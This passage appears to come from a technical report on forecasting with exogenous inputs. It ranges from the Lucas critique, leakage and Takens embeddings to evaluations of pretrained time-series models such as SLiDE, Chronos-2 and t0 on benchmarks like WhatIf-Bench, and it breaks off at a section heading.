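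Waggoner and Zha (1998), in *Conditional Forecasts in Dynamic Multivariate Models*, distinguish conditions on variables from conditions on shocks. Different causal interpretations of a VAR can fit the data equally well. They all give the same forecast when the condition is on a variable, such as the interest rate, but the forecast depends on the interpretation when the condition is on a shock, such as a surprise move by the central bank. Forecasters can therefore use conditions on variables without choosing a causal interpretation, but for the same reason these conditions can't by themselves answer a causal question.

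Their main contribution was to put probability bands around conditional forecasts. A condition can be *hard*, such as fixing the interest rate at exactly 5 per cent, or *soft*, such as keeping it within a range. The assumed path is also evidence about the model's coefficients, since some coefficients make that path much more likely than others. Their method for hard conditions therefore alternates between drawing a future from the model and re-estimating the coefficients as if that future were additional data.

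One test of the method used six monthly American series from 1959 to 1980 to forecast the next four years. The forecasts were conditioned on the actual federal funds rate from 1981 to 1984, so the test was ex post. With the coefficients fixed at their most likely values, the model forecast a far more severe recession in 1982 than the actual 2.1 per cent fall in output. Allowing for uncertainty about the coefficients widened and shifted the forecast bands, and most actual outcomes were inside or close to the 68 per cent bands. The test is evidence about how to compute such forecasts, but it shows little about what a different interest-rate policy would have done.

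*Conditional projection methods for large-scale Bayesian VARs* (2026) shows how much the choice of condition matters in a scenario where a supply disruption raises oil prices. Conditioning on the price alone attributes part of the rise to expanding demand, because oil prices and demand have often risen together. The growth forecasts then include the effects of a boom, which presumably makes the disruption look milder than it would be. Requiring the oil shock alone to produce the price path avoids this, but the shocks needed are much less likely, especially in severe scenarios.

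The timing of surprises also matters, because households and firms respond to the inputs they expect. A VAR forecast can hold interest rates low for two years by assuming either a new surprise every quarter or one announcement that people believe. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) takes the second approach by placing the condition on the *expected* path of rates, so that the public is surprised once.

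### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that this makes standard econometric models useless for comparing policies. People's decisions depend on the policy they expect, so changing the policy changes the coefficients of any model fitted to past decisions.

Suppose firms cut investment by 2 units for each percentage point they expect next year's interest rate to be above normal. Under the old policy, nine-tenths of any deviation lasts into the next year, so a regression of investment on the current rate gives a coefficient of −1.8. If the central bank starts reversing every rise within a year, firms stop reacting to the current rate, but the regression still forecasts that investment will fall by 1.8 units for each point the rate rises. The coefficient depends on both the firms' behaviour and the bank's policy rule, so the interest rate is not super exogenous for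 it. Lucas did not think this problem ruins ordinary short-term forecasts, which don't assume a new policy.

One good reply is that many policy questions concern small changes. If eight-tenths of a deviation lasts instead of nine-tenths, the correct coefficient is −1.6, and the old model is off by only 0.2 per point. The economists Eric Leeper and Tao Zha developed this argument for "modest interventions", which are too small or too brief for people to conclude that the rules have changed.

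Another reply is to test whether the coefficients change. The forecaster finds dates when the behaviour of the input changed and checks whether the output's equation changed with it. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, reviewed all the articles in a large citation index that cited Lucas's paper. They found virtually no evidence that the critique mattered empirically, and their own tests on British money demand supported a stable relation. These results seriously challenge the dismissal of all policy forecasts on principle. But a relation that held through past policy changes may still break under a larger one, and a test on a short record can easily miss a moderate shift.

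Caravello, McKay and Wolf (2023), in *Evaluating Policy Counterfactuals*, accept the critique and ask how little a forecaster needs to know to get around it. They assume that a policy rule affects households and firms only through the present and expected future values of the policy instrument. In the investment example, the forecaster would therefore use −2, the reaction to an expected rate, instead of −1.8. For a broad class of linear models, they prove that the forecaster can then work out what would happen under another rule from two things: forecasts made with all the information that people in the economy have, and the effects of changing the instrument's expected value at each future date. The forecaster does not need to identify the shocks that caused past business cycles.

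The available evidence mostly concerns interest-rate changes that soon fade. Caravello and colleagues found this evidence nearly sufficient for some questions, such as how the Great Recession would have unfolded if interest rates could have fallen below zero. They estimate that rates would have fallen to about −4 per cent, which would have stabilised output but made inflation somewhat higher.

The evidence was not sufficient for the inflation that began in 2021, where the response would have involved promises about interest rates far in the future. Standard models fitted to the evidence implied that such promises could lower inflation without reducing output in the short run. Models in which people are less forward-looking fitted the same evidence and implied a much weaker effect. So for long-lasting policy changes, the forecast still depends heavily on which theory of expectations the forecaster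 accepts.

### Inputs recorded after the fact

Feedback can also cause *leakage*, where a forecasting model receives information in testing that it could not have in use. Suppose a developer forecasts the 1 p.m. temperature using the heating for the hour starting at 1 p.m. as a "future input". The thermostat sets this heating from the 1 p.m. temperature, so the model can recover the temperature exactly by dividing the heating by −0.3. Its test error is zero, whereas a forecast from the noon temperature has an error variance of 1.

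To use the model, the developer first has to forecast the heating. The best forecast of it is −0.3 times the best forecast of the temperature, so dividing by −0.3 only gives back the forecast from the noon temperature. The division also multiplies the variance of any extra error in the heating forecast by about 11. Holding back the latest part of the record for testing doesn't expose the problem, because the same relation between heating and temperature holds in that part too.

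Leakage is less obvious when the target is only one of the things that affect the input. Flu prescriptions would look like an excellent input for forecasting flu cases in the same week, as would overtime hours for forecasting a factory's output. Choi and colleagues used the number of customers in a shop as an input in one of their tests. That number is known only when the shop closes, along with the sales, so they made the models forecast it to avoid leakage. The grid operator's demand forecast in the electricity tests is a legitimate input, even though it predicts the target itself, as long as the archive contains the version issued in advance. Economic statistics need similar care because statistical offices revise them for years, and the figure in today's database may not be the one a forecaster would have seen.

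A test with a leaked input gives a bound that no forecaster could approach, because predicting the input would require predicting the target's own disturbances. An ordinary ex post test on observed weather does not have this problem, because the weather does not respond to the room. In this room the draughts have a variance of 1, so a one-hour error variance below 1 would prove leakage. In a real system nobody knows the minimum error variance exactly, so it is more reliable to record when each value became available and discard any that came after the forecast origin.

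### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A published forecast can become an input, because people react to it. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a correct public forecast is often still possible if the forecaster knows how people will react.

Suppose the room will reach 24 degrees if nobody interferes, and the occupants open the windows more the warmer the forecast is. Each degree of forecast above 20 lowers the actual temperature by half a degree. Publishing 24 leads to a temperature of 22, so the forecaster looks wrong despite understanding the room perfectly. The correct public forecast f has to satisfy

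f = 24 − 0.5 (f − 20)

which gives 22.7 degrees. Grunberg and Modigliani's argument needs only that the reaction is continuous and that outcomes stay within a bounded range. The curve of outcomes must then cross the line where outcome and forecast are equal.

A forecaster who doesn't know the reaction might publish 24, see 22, publish 22 the next day, see 23, and so on. The forecasts converge to 22.7 here. If each extra degree in the forecast lowered the temperature by 1.5 degrees, the correct forecast would be 21.6, but the same procedure would go from 24 to 18 to 27, moving further from it each time. If the occupants open all the windows whenever the forecast exceeds 22, bringing the room down to 20, no single number is correct, because a forecast of 22 or less leads to 24 degrees and a higher one leads to 20.

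In a control loop, the forecast is meant to change the inputs, because the controller picks the plan with the best forecast outcome. A forecaster that is accurate on average can therefore still mislead the controller. *Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control* (Preciado, 2026) gives a simple case in which the next state is the present state plus the chosen input plus a disturbance. The controller's objective penalizes both the state's distance from a reference value and the use of the input.

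Suppose that in half of all cases the best plan aims 2 units above the reference and the forecast of the disturbance is 0.5 too low. In the other half, the plan aims 2 units below and the forecast is 0.5 too high. The forecast errors average zero, but in both cases the disturbance pushes the state further from the reference than expected. The expected squared distance is 2 larger than the controller calculated, assuming the controller has the disturbance's mean square right. A useful check must therefore weight each forecast error by how much it matters for the chosen plan.

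These weights change when the system meets some situations more often than before. Preciado derives a way to check in advance which of these changes a forecaster can tolerate. In simulations, a correction aimed at the controller's decisions reduced costs by 2.6 per cent, while a generic correction of the same size reduced them by 3.2 per cent, so the specialised one had no advantage. On 100,000 new simulated episodes, both corrected forecasters passed the check over the whole range of changes considered, while the uncorrected one failed throughout.

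The guarantee assumes that the forecaster and the controller stay fixed and that the same situation still leads to the same distribution of outcomes. It would not apply if occupants learned that the controller heats the room early in the morning and started opening the windows at dawn.

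## Nonlinear systems and learned hidden states

Most of the calculations so far depend on linearity, which lets a forecaster add up the effects of different causes. A system without this property still has a state, inputs and outputs. With noise left out, its general form is

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

y(t) = g(x(t))

where f and g can be any functions.

Suppose the heated room gets a radiator that contains water at 50 degrees. The input u is now the opening of its valve, from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open), and the heat that reaches the room is proportional to the temperature difference between the water and the room:

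x(t+1) = 0.8 x(t) + 0.2 u(t) (50 − x(t))

Compared with keeping the valve closed, opening it for an hour adds 10 degrees to a room at 0 but only 5 to a room at 25, so the effect of the input depends on the state. The free and forced responses also no longer add up to the total response. In an hour, a room at 25 degrees falls to 20 with the valve closed, and a room at 0 rises to 10 with it open. The sum is 30, but a room at 25 with the valve open stays at 25.

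Uncertain inputs also need more care in a nonlinear system. Suppose the room is at 0 degrees and the valve will be either open or closed for the next two hours, with equal probability. The room will end at either 16 degrees or 0, so the best forecast is 8. Using the average valve opening of one half in the equation gives 8.5. The two numbers would agree in a linear system, but here the forecaster has to average the possible outcomes.

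In a nonlinear system, unlike a linear one, observability can depend on the inputs. If the temperature of the water is unknown, it is a hidden constant, and we can infer it from the thermometer log only if the valve was open at some point.

The definition of the state and the floor on a history-only forecaster's error carry over unchanged.

### Rebuilding the state from a window of readings

In an observable linear system with n state variables, n exact readings and the inputs between them determine the state. Around 1980, Floris Takens proved a similar result for nonlinear systems without inputs. *Delay Embeddings for Forced Systems. I. Deterministic Forcing* (Stark, 1999) gives the precise statement. If the state moves deterministically on a smooth, bounded space of dimension m, then for typical systems and typical instruments, d = 2m + 1 successive readings correspond one-to-one with the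 state, and the correspondence is smooth in both directions. The next reading is therefore a function of the last d readings, and a forecaster can estimate that function from past readings.

The number 2m + 1 comes from counting equations and unknowns. Two states are indistinguishable if all d of their readings agree. A pair of states is described by 2m numbers, and agreement imposes d equations on them, so when d is greater than 2m, usually no two different states satisfy them all. For example, the angle of a turning wheel is a state of dimension 1. Plotting pairs of successive readings gives a closed curve in the plane, which may cross itself like a figure eight. At the crossing, two different angles produce the same two readings. With three readings the curve lies in space, where a slight change to the system or the instrument separates the two strands. Many systems need fewer than 2m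 + 1 readings.

The theorem assumes readings without noise, so its result for typical cases may not help in practice. A speedometer gives no information about the cart's position. If its reading depended on position by one part in a million, the position would become observable in theory, but the error of a real instrument would swamp so small an effect.

Takens's theorem doesn't cover driven systems, even if the state includes whatever drives them. The theorem applies only to typical systems, and Stark points out that in typical combined systems, the driven part also acts back on its driver and the instrument also measures the driver directly. Driven systems are exceptions; a thermometer in a room, for example, doesn't measure the heater's timer. *Memory in Behavioral Models as Motion on a Slow Invariant Manifold* (2026) makes the same objection to a method for modelling driven devices and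 names Stark's theorem as the applicable one.

Stark proved two replacements for the case where the driver follows a deterministic rule of its own with n state variables. If the forecaster knows nothing about the driver, 2(m + n) + 1 readings of the output are typically enough to reconstruct both the system and its driver. If the forecaster knows the driver's state, 2m + 1 readings are enough for almost every state of the driver. With m = 2 and n = 3, the windows are 11 and 5 readings, respectively. The outputs alone can thus reveal an unrecorded timer, as they did in the linear room, but this requires a longer window.

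The theorem for unknown drivers does not cover the common practice of sampling a periodically driven system exactly once per period, such as recording a daily temperature cycle only at noon. Stark notes that the window can still reconstruct the dynamics from one reading to the next.

Many inputs follow no such rule, because people choose them or chance determines them. *Delay Embeddings for Forced Systems. II. Stochastic Forcing* (Stark, Broomhead and Davies, 2003) extended the theory to arbitrary and random inputs. Each reading in the window then depends on the state at the start of the window and on all the inputs since. The same readings can therefore come from different states if the inputs differ, so the window must contain past inputs as well as past outputs.

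### NARMAX models

These theorems guarantee that a forecasting function exists but say nothing about its form. Control engineers had already begun to fit such functions directly. Leontaritis and Billings (1984), in *Input-Output Parametric Models for Nonlinear Systems. Part 1*, derived recursive input-output equations for nonlinear systems by another route, 15 years before Stark's paper, and their second part extended them to systems with noise. The result is the NARMAX model, a nonlinear version of ARMAX:

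y(t) = F(y(t−1), …, y(t−p), u(t−1), …, u(t−q), e(t−1), …, e(t−r)) + e(t)

For the room with the radiator and a perfect thermometer, F needs only the latest reading and valve opening:

y(t+1) = 0.8 y(t) + 10 u(t) − 0.2 u(t) y(t)

This model differs from a linear one only in its product term. Least squares can still estimate the coefficients, because the product is another column in the regression.

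If the thermometer has an error v, the equation gains the terms v(t+1) − (0.8 − 0.2 u(t)) v(t). The forecaster should then remove an amount of the old error that depends on the valve, so the past innovations belong inside F. The record doesn't contain these innovations, so the forecaster has to compute them one by one from the beginning. According to documentation from the software company MathWorks, this makes training more complex. Chen and Billings (1989) show that past innovations and inputs together contain the same information as past outputs and inputs, so one can also write the prediction as the response of a deterministic system to u and e. This is the nonlinear counterpart of the innovations form.

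This generality requires many coefficients. A cubic polynomial in ten past values has 286, and estimating each one adds to the forecast error. The record must also contain more variety than a linear model needs. If the valve was only ever fully open or fully closed, u² always equals u, and no amount of random switching can show how the room responds to a half-open valve.

### Chaos and the free response

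A forecaster who knows f exactly may still be unable to forecast far ahead. A standard example is the equation x(t+1) = 4 x(t) (1 − x(t)), a simple model of a population that fluctuates between 0 and 1. Starting values of 0.300 and 0.301 lead to 0.840 and 0.842 after one step, and to 0.448 and 0.719 after eight.

On average, the gap doubles with every step until it is as large as the fluctuations themselves. The *largest Lyapunov exponent*, λ, is the average rate at which the gap's natural logarithm grows, here 0.69 per step. Bounded systems with a positive λ are chaotic. An initial error ε reaches a tolerable limit T after about ln(T/ε)/λ steps, so an error of 0.001 grows to 0.1 after six to seven steps. Making the first reading a thousand times more accurate adds only about ten steps to the useful forecast horizon.

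In the epidemic example, errors also grew exponentially, but so did the number of cases. A chaotic series stays within a bounded range, so the free response eventually predicts coming values no better than the long-run average does. Knowing the future inputs exactly doesn't remove this limit, because their effects depend on a state that the forecaster no longer knows. The inputs can still help predict averages, as the season does long after a weather forecast has stopped being useful.

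Louw and Ortega (2025), in *Learning the climate of dynamical systems with state-space systems*, distinguish forecasting individual values from forecasting their probability distribution. The known bound on the error of a forecast of individual values grows exponentially with the horizon, at a rate set by the top Lyapunov exponent. They prove that a forecast of the whole distribution can stay close to the truth at every horizon if the model is sufficiently accurate and the system's long-run behaviour changes little when its equations change slightly. They also cite an earlier experiment in which two models of a chaotic system both forecast well at short range and failed later. After that, one model produced a series unlike the data, while the other's series still looked like the original system.

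### Linear models in more variables

Linear models are much easier to roll forward than nonlinear ones, and a method that goes back to the mathematician Bernard Koopman (1931) keeps that advantage by adding variables. Suppose a voltage u drives a current i through a wire, and the current heats the wire to a temperature T:

i(t+1) = 0.5 i(t) + u(t)

T(t+1) = 0.8 T(t) + i(t)²

The i² term makes the system nonlinear. If s = i² is added as a third variable and the voltage is off, then s(t+1) = 0.25 s(t) and T(t+1) = 0.8 T(t) + s(t), so i, T and s together follow a linear equation exactly. Most nonlinear systems need infinitely many extra variables to become exactly linear, so a practical Koopman model uses a finite number as an approximation.

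Inputs spoil the trick. With the voltage on, the equation for s becomes

s(t+1) = 0.25 s(t) + i(t) u(t) + u(t)²

The product i u makes the effect of the voltage depend on the current. When the voltage is 2, s stays at 16 if the current is 4, but falls from 16 to 0 if the current is −4. A model in which the input only adds its own term, here u², forecasts 8 in both cases.

The exact Koopman form of a system with inputs therefore has an input matrix that varies with the state and the input, as Pütz and colleagues explain. Their forecasting model, SLiDE, deliberately omits the dependence on the state. They prove that if the omitted part stays below a certain size and the linear part is stable, the resulting error in the extra variables stays bounded however long the horizon. The bound covers only the error from this omission, not errors in what the model learns from data.

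### How SLiDE works

SLiDE has a hidden vector z, a square matrix W and three small neural networks. The network P turns an input into a push on z, D does the same for a measured output, and Q converts z into a forecast. In this report's timing, the model reads the past with

z(t) = W z(t−1) + P(u(t−1)) + D(y(t))

starting from zero at the beginning of the window. This is the encoder, which estimates the present state. After the forecast origin there are no more readings, so the D term drops out:

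z(t+1) = W z(t) + P(u(t)), with forecast Q(z(t+1))

Each future input thus adds its own contribution, and W carries all the contributions forward in the same way. The full model runs two such blocks in parallel and adds their forecasts.

W and P are the same in both equations, which keeps the model small and forces the encoder to describe the past with the dynamics that the forecast will use. The Kalman filter of the linear room keeps 80 per cent of its old prediction each hour when it forecasts, but only 34 per cent while readings arrive, because each new reading replaces some of it. Because SLiDE shares W and P, a purely linear version that works hour by hour couldn't reproduce both numbers exactly.

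Pütz and colleagues tested SLiDE on day-ahead electricity prices in five markets, on grocery sales in Ecuador, and on a simulated vibrating structure. The inputs for the electricity price test are forecasts of variables such as demand and wind generation that were available the day before, so that test is ex ante. SLiDE had the best average rank of the ten models compared, though not the lowest error on every data set.

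SLiDE's advantage was largest when the inputs differed most from the training data. In the German market, 93 of the 437 test days had an input value outside the training range. On those days its mean squared error was about 20 per cent lower than the best competitor's, against about 5 per cent on other days. The vibrating structure was a stricter test, in which the models learned from a force whose frequency rose steadily and then had to forecast the response to a mixture of many frequencies. SLiDE's mean absolute error was 30 per cent lower than the next best model's.

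To find out which parts of the design mattered, Pütz and colleagues replaced W with a nonlinear network in one variant. In another, they replaced the step-by-step encoder with a dense network that reads the whole window at once. The table shows the errors, which are comparable only within a row.

| Test | SLiDE | Nonlinear rollout | Dense encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration, familiar kind of force | 0.085 | 0.035 | 0.091 |
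| Vibration, unseen kind of force | 0.296 | 0.741 | 0.360 |
| German prices, inputs in range | 0.156 | 0.160 | 0.165 |
| German prices, inputs out of range | 0.278 | 0.285 | 0.342 |
| Grocery sales, promotions in range | 0.406 | 0.400 | 0.401 |
| Grocery sales, promotions out of range | 0.670 | 0.877 | 0.819 |

On the vibration test, the nonlinear rollout had less than half of SLiDE's error under a familiar force, but two and a half times SLiDE's error under a new one. The structure is nonlinear, so the extra flexibility helped the model fit some of its real behavior, but the model apparently also fit patterns specific to the training force. Adding back the state dependence that SLiDE omits had a similar effect, with errors of 0.064 under the familiar force and 0.370 under the new one.

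The evidence for a linear rollout is weaker on real data. The two rollouts performed almost equally on German prices, even out of range, and the sales result comes from 60 of 1,579 series in a single 28-day period. The special encoder isn't essential either, since a larger, attention-based encoder did about as well under the unseen force.

The forecasts also depend on the quality of the inputs. When Pütz and colleagues added noise to the future inputs and retrained the models, SLiDE's error under the familiar force nearly tripled, to 0.243. A competing Koopman model had a lower error than SLiDE on clean inputs, but with noise its error rose from 0.064 to 0.250, slightly above SLiDE's.

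The strongest oscillations of the learned W roughly match the known natural frequency of the simulated structure, so W has captured some of the real dynamics. W is also stable on every data set, so the free response fades. A model of this kind can't sustain fluctuations, chaotic or otherwise, unless the inputs keep driving it.

### Two meanings of "state space model"

In machine learning, "state space model" often refers to a family of neural networks that includes Mamba. Their equations look like those of the heated room, but the symbols mean something else. *Context-Selective State Space Models* (Zattra, Baggio and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the "exogenous input" u(k) is the k-th element of the sequence the network reads, and the output y(k) is used to predict u(k+1).

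| Symbol | In control theory | In Mamba and similar networks |
|---|---|---|
| u | A variable that acts on the system from outside | The latest element of the series itself |
| y | The measured series | The network's prediction |
| x | The condition of the system | The network's memory of what it has read |

Such a network is more like the Kalman filter than like the room. Without a heating log, the filter for the room is x̂(t+1) = 0.12 x̂(t) + 0.68 y(t) + 5, where the input is the thermometer reading y(t). Louw and Ortega use "state-space system" in the same sense, and their systems forecast several steps ahead by taking their own last prediction as the next input.

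A Mamba forecaster that reads only past values of the target is therefore a history-only forecaster, so the error floor applies to it in full. It is nonlinear because its matrices change with each element it reads, but this adds no information about the outside world. Developers can supply outside variables as extra columns, and a few designs combine Mamba with true inputs, such as MamKO, one of the models in the SLiDE comparison. A reader can't tell from the label alone whether a model can use a planned heating schedule.

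### Should forecasters try to recover the system?

In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Durstewitz, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) argue that forecasters can't solve their hardest problems without dynamical systems theory. They think almost every time series comes from an underlying system, and that the best possible forecast would come from knowing that system's equations. They recommend training models on simulated data from chaotic systems to reproduce the underlying system's long-term behaviour, instead of only minimising short-term error.

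The evidence comes from 10,000-step forecasts of energy, weather, traffic and physiological data. Models trained this way reproduced the long-run statistics much better than ordinary forecasting models, whose forecasts diverged, went flat or settled into a simple cycle. DynaMix, one of the models trained this way, was trained on only 34 simulated systems and has about 0.01 per cent as many parameters as Chronos, a widely used pretrained forecaster. It often had a lower short-term error than Chronos as well.

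A flat line is the best long-range forecast by squared error, so the flat forecasts are weaker evidence than they seem. Durstewitz and colleagues accept that such error measures become meaningless for chaotic systems after some time, and propose comparing statistical properties instead. Those properties are needed to estimate how often a river will flood, but not to give a single number for next month's flow.

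They also discuss the objection that most of the theory concerns deterministic systems with at most three variables, no outside influences and a fully visible state, whereas real series come from large, noisy and partly hidden systems. For such systems, knowledge of external events may matter more than the series' own history. They reply that theory also exists for driven and noisy systems, that delay windows can compensate for hidden variables, and that nearly all their models can accept inputs.

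The last reply is the least convincing. It is easy to build a model that accepts inputs, but neither short-term error nor long-run statistics show whether it responds correctly when the inputs change. Durstewitz and colleagues also consider most complex systems in nature and society to be chaotic, but an irregular series isn't proof of chaos. The log of the heated room is irregular because its inputs are, and the effect of the room's starting temperature disappears within a day. For a system like that, a better model of the dynamics can't replace information about the heater. Durstewitz and colleagues have a stronger case when the dynamics are about to change, as when rising greenhouse gases push part of the climate past a tipping point, because past patterns are then little help. They concede, though, that forecasting such changes is impossible in full generality.

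In the ICML paper *From Observations to States*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked inside accurate forecasting networks and found little that resembles a state. In one network trained on electricity data, the hidden vectors of neighbouring time steps were on average 94 units apart after normalisation, compared with 13 for the data themselves. They call this disorder "latent chaos", a term unrelated to Lyapunov exponents. They attribute it to the training objective, which rewards accurate forecasts regardless of how the network produces them.

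To fix this, they first train an autoencoder, a network that converts the measurements at each moment into a hidden vector and back again, and then freeze it. A forecasting network then learns to predict future hidden vectors from past ones, and the autoencoder's decoder converts the predicted vectors back into measurements. Across six forecasting networks and six data sets, the average squared error fell in 35 of 36 combinations. The exception was DLinear, a simple linear model, on road traffic, where the error rose from 0.525 to 0.552.

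Some of the gains may come from correcting weaknesses in the original models. On electricity demand, the new method cut one network's error by more than a quarter, from 0.268 to 0.194, but DLinear's error was already 0.201 without it. The method reduced DLinear's error by 9 per cent, to 0.182.

The hidden vectors are also not states in the control-theory sense. The autoencoder encodes each moment separately, so it can't recover a cart's velocity from its position, and the forecasting network still has to estimate such variables from the window. A model trained only on outputs can learn the state, as the two-layer linear model of Sattar and colleagues shows. But Yang and colleagues' results show that a low forecast error is not evidence that a network has found the state.

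## How current forecasting models use inputs

A network can forecast accurately without having found the system's state or learned how the output responds to inputs. This is a practical worry with *pretrained time-series models*, which many papers call time-series foundation models. Developers train such a model once on a large and varied collection of series, and it then forecasts new series without further fitting. *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these models with methods such as ARIMA, which need a new fit for every data set. Chronos-2, one of the pretrained models, has to infer the effect of each input from the record it receives.

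### Three ways to treat inputs

Some pretrained models, such as the t0 family, process the inputs together with the target. The t0 models cut every series into patches of 32 steps and pass them through two kinds of layers. Both use *attention*, a weighted average over other patches whose weights depend on the patches' content. One kind averages along time within a single series. The other averages across series at the same position in time, and this is where an input can affect the forecast of the target.

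Information can flow from known future inputs to the target, but not from the target to those inputs. This restriction prevents future target values from leaking into forecasts during training. Without it, the network's representation of the heating at 3 p.m. could include the temperature at 3 p.m., which a forecast made at noon could then use.

t0-alpha, the first model in its family, learned to use future inputs entirely from artificial data. The real series in its training collection include some past inputs but no known future ones. The known future inputs come from 1.1 million generated series, some built from random networks of cause and effect and others from hand-designed effects such as level shifts and delayed responses. A few of the generated inputs deliberately have no effect on the target.

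Another approach is to use a pretrained network for the target alone and add a linear regression on the inputs. TimesFM 2.5 does this, fitting a new regression to each record. Like the regression with autocorrelated errors in the heated-room example, this regression presumably can't represent lingering heat unless the forecaster also supplies lagged or averaged heating.

Finally, models such as TiRex and Moirai 2.0 ignore the inputs, so the error floor for history-only forecasters applies to them.

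Longarini, Rongoni and colleagues (2026), in *Time series Foundation Models based on Physics-Informed Synthetic Histories*, compared all three treatments on 440 solar power sites in Australia, Britain and the United States. The task was to forecast the daily output of a newly installed system, which has no output record. They therefore generated an artificial record from the system's specifications and past weather, then forecast a year in 15-day steps. After each step they extended the record with the model's own forecasts in one version and with the measured output in the other. The table shows the mean absolute error in kilowatt-hours per day per kilowatt of capacity.

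| Model | Treatment of weather inputs | Record extended with own forecasts | Record extended with measured output |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-TS | Joint | 1.03 | 0.51 |
| Chronos-2 | Joint | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | Added regression | 1.06 | 0.60 |
| TiRex | None | 1.60 | 1.06 |
| Moirai 2.0 | None | 1.32 | 1.11 |
| Prophet | Regression for each site, not pretrained | 1.01 | 1.01 |

With measured output, the models that used the weather had about half the error of those that ignored it. With the weather but no measured output, Chronos-2's error was only about 2 per cent lower than that of Prophet, a classical method that combines a trend, seasonal terms and a regression, and TabPFN-TS's error was slightly higher than Prophet's. The measurements show how a particular installation responds to sunshine. Prophet's forecasts hardly changed when measurements arrived, so the last column somewhat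 overstates the pretrained models' advantage.

In this ex post test, all the models received the weather that actually occurred, so Longarini and colleagues call their error estimates optimistic. The models also differ in size and training data, so the table can't isolate the effect of the treatment.

### The same model with and without inputs

To isolate the effect of inputs, Meyer and colleagues ran the forecasting model t0-alpha twice on each of 42 tasks from a public benchmark, once with the inputs and once without. They measured skill on a scale where 100 is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better than repeating the value from one season earlier. On the 30 tasks with known future inputs, the inputs raised the skill score from 36.7 to 43.0, reducing the average loss by about 10 per cent. On the 12 tasks with past inputs only, they raised it from 32.9 to 35.6, reducing the loss by about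 4 per cent.

The gains from adding inputs varied widely. For German day-ahead electricity prices, adding the grid operator's forecasts of demand and of wind and solar generation cut the loss by 51 per cent. These forecasts are available a day ahead, so this test is ex ante. For a drugstore chain's daily sales, adding planned promotions, holidays and opening days cut the loss by 43 per cent. For weekly and monthly versions of the M5 sales data, adding prices and events changed the loss by less than 2 per cent in either direction.

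Adding future inputs made the forecasts worse on 11 of the 30 tasks. The largest increase in loss was 15 per cent, on electricity data at 15-minute intervals with weather inputs. The model has to infer from a limited record whether an input matters, and the decoys in its training data did not make it fully reliable at this.

On the German price task, Meyer and colleagues also tested corrupted inputs. Shifting the operator's forecasts by 16 hours roughly doubled the loss, which cancelled almost all of the gain from using them. When the hours were scrambled at random, the price forecasts were still better than without the inputs. Past and future values were both scrambled, so the model could learn from the past values that the hourly pattern was useless. In the experiment by Choi and colleagues, an input was reliable until the forecast origin and useless afterwards. The past data gave no sign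 of this change, and the models did much worse than without the input.

Comparing TiRex with TiRex-2 gives a rough idea of how much inputs improve forecasts on a benchmark. TiRex uses only the target, and TiRex-2 also uses inputs. TiRex-2's skill is 2.9 points higher across all 100 tasks and 6.1 points higher across the 42 with inputs. The training data also changed, so the inputs don't account for all of the difference.

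### An input that runs ahead of the target

In the example of the boiler and the three-hour pipe, a log of past heating was enough to forecast the next three hours because the heat had already left the boiler. Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations without Fundamentals*, tested whether pretrained models can use a past input in this way. They gave Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto 208 steps of a target and of an input, and asked for the next 48 steps of the target. The input was an exact copy of the target shifted 48 steps earlier, so a model could forecast without error by copying the input's last 48 values.

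One of the targets was a random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. Repeating the last value is the best possible forecast from its history alone. Chronos-2's error was 1.02 times the error of that forecast when the model wasn't given the input, and 0.98 times when it was. The other two models made similarly little use of the input.

When the copy instead had no lead, and Chronos-2 received its future values as a known future input, the forecast was almost perfect. So the model can use an input that lines up with the target in time, but it does not find the delay. One possible reason is the layered design described above. If the target takes in the inputs only at the same position in time, the model first has to carry a value from 48 steps earlier forward along the input's own series.

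The result suggests that a forecaster who knows the delay can work around the problem by shifting the input forward by that amount and supplying it as a known future input. The moving averages in the heat-pump study helped Chronos-2 in a similar way, because they already captured part of the relationship between old inputs and the present.

Ghoroghchian and colleagues also trained Chronos-2 further on random series with leading inputs, which reduced its error relative to repeating the last value by 24 per cent. They take this as confirmation that the design can support the behaviour, but the evidence is weak because simple copying would have removed the whole error. Further training on all their test patterns together brought only marginal gains.

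One test used two gauges about 100 miles apart on the Delaware River. Water takes roughly 14 hours to travel between them, so the upstream gauge shows much of what will happen downstream over the next 14 hours. Adding the upstream flow as an input reduced the scaled error of DLinear, a linear model with 840 parameters trained on these data, from 8.82 to 6.69. It reduced Chronos-2's error only from 7.16 to 6.74.

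With the upstream record, the two models were almost equally accurate, because Chronos-2 was better at forecasting the river's own pattern and DLinear gained more from the input. The difference in gain was much larger in an artificial test where the input was the future price of a share, which cut DLinear's error by 62 per cent and Chronos-2's by 6 per cent.

### Input values the record does not contain

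Planners often want to know what happens at a price or a load they have never tried. *WhatIf-Bench* tests forecasts of this kind with 37,665 tasks that use 100 target series from simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks. Its developers added effects they had designed to these series, so they know the correct response to any input value.

Each task contains a record with one to 64 past events. In an event, one to five inputs move away from their normal values for a while, and the target responds. The model then receives the inputs of one further event and forecasts the target. In a *Replay* task, that event repeats the input values of a past one. In a *Novel* task, its input values go beyond the range in the record.

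The tests covered pretrained time-series models, general-purpose language models and simple regressions. The language models received the target and the inputs as numbers in text. The skill score is the reduction in error compared with a forecast that repeats the last value.

| Forecaster | Type | Skill on Replay | Skill on Novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Language model | 85% | 50% |
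| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Language model | 84% | 43% |
| TimesFM-3 | Pretrained time-series model | about 75% | about 42% |
| TS-ICL | Pretrained time-series model | 80% | 24% |
| XGBoost | Regression with decision trees | 65% | 7% |
| Linear regression | Regression | 49% | −7% |

Every forecaster did worse on Novel tasks, which use new input values, than on Replay tasks, which use familiar ones. Skill ranged from 48 to 85 per cent on Replay and from −7 to 50 per cent on Novel. Claude Opus 4.8's error rose from 15 to 50 per cent of the naive forecast's. TS-ICL was among the best on Replay but lost more than two-thirds of its skill on Novel, so a good result on familiar input values is a poor guide to performance on new ones.

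#### Why several inputs make it harder

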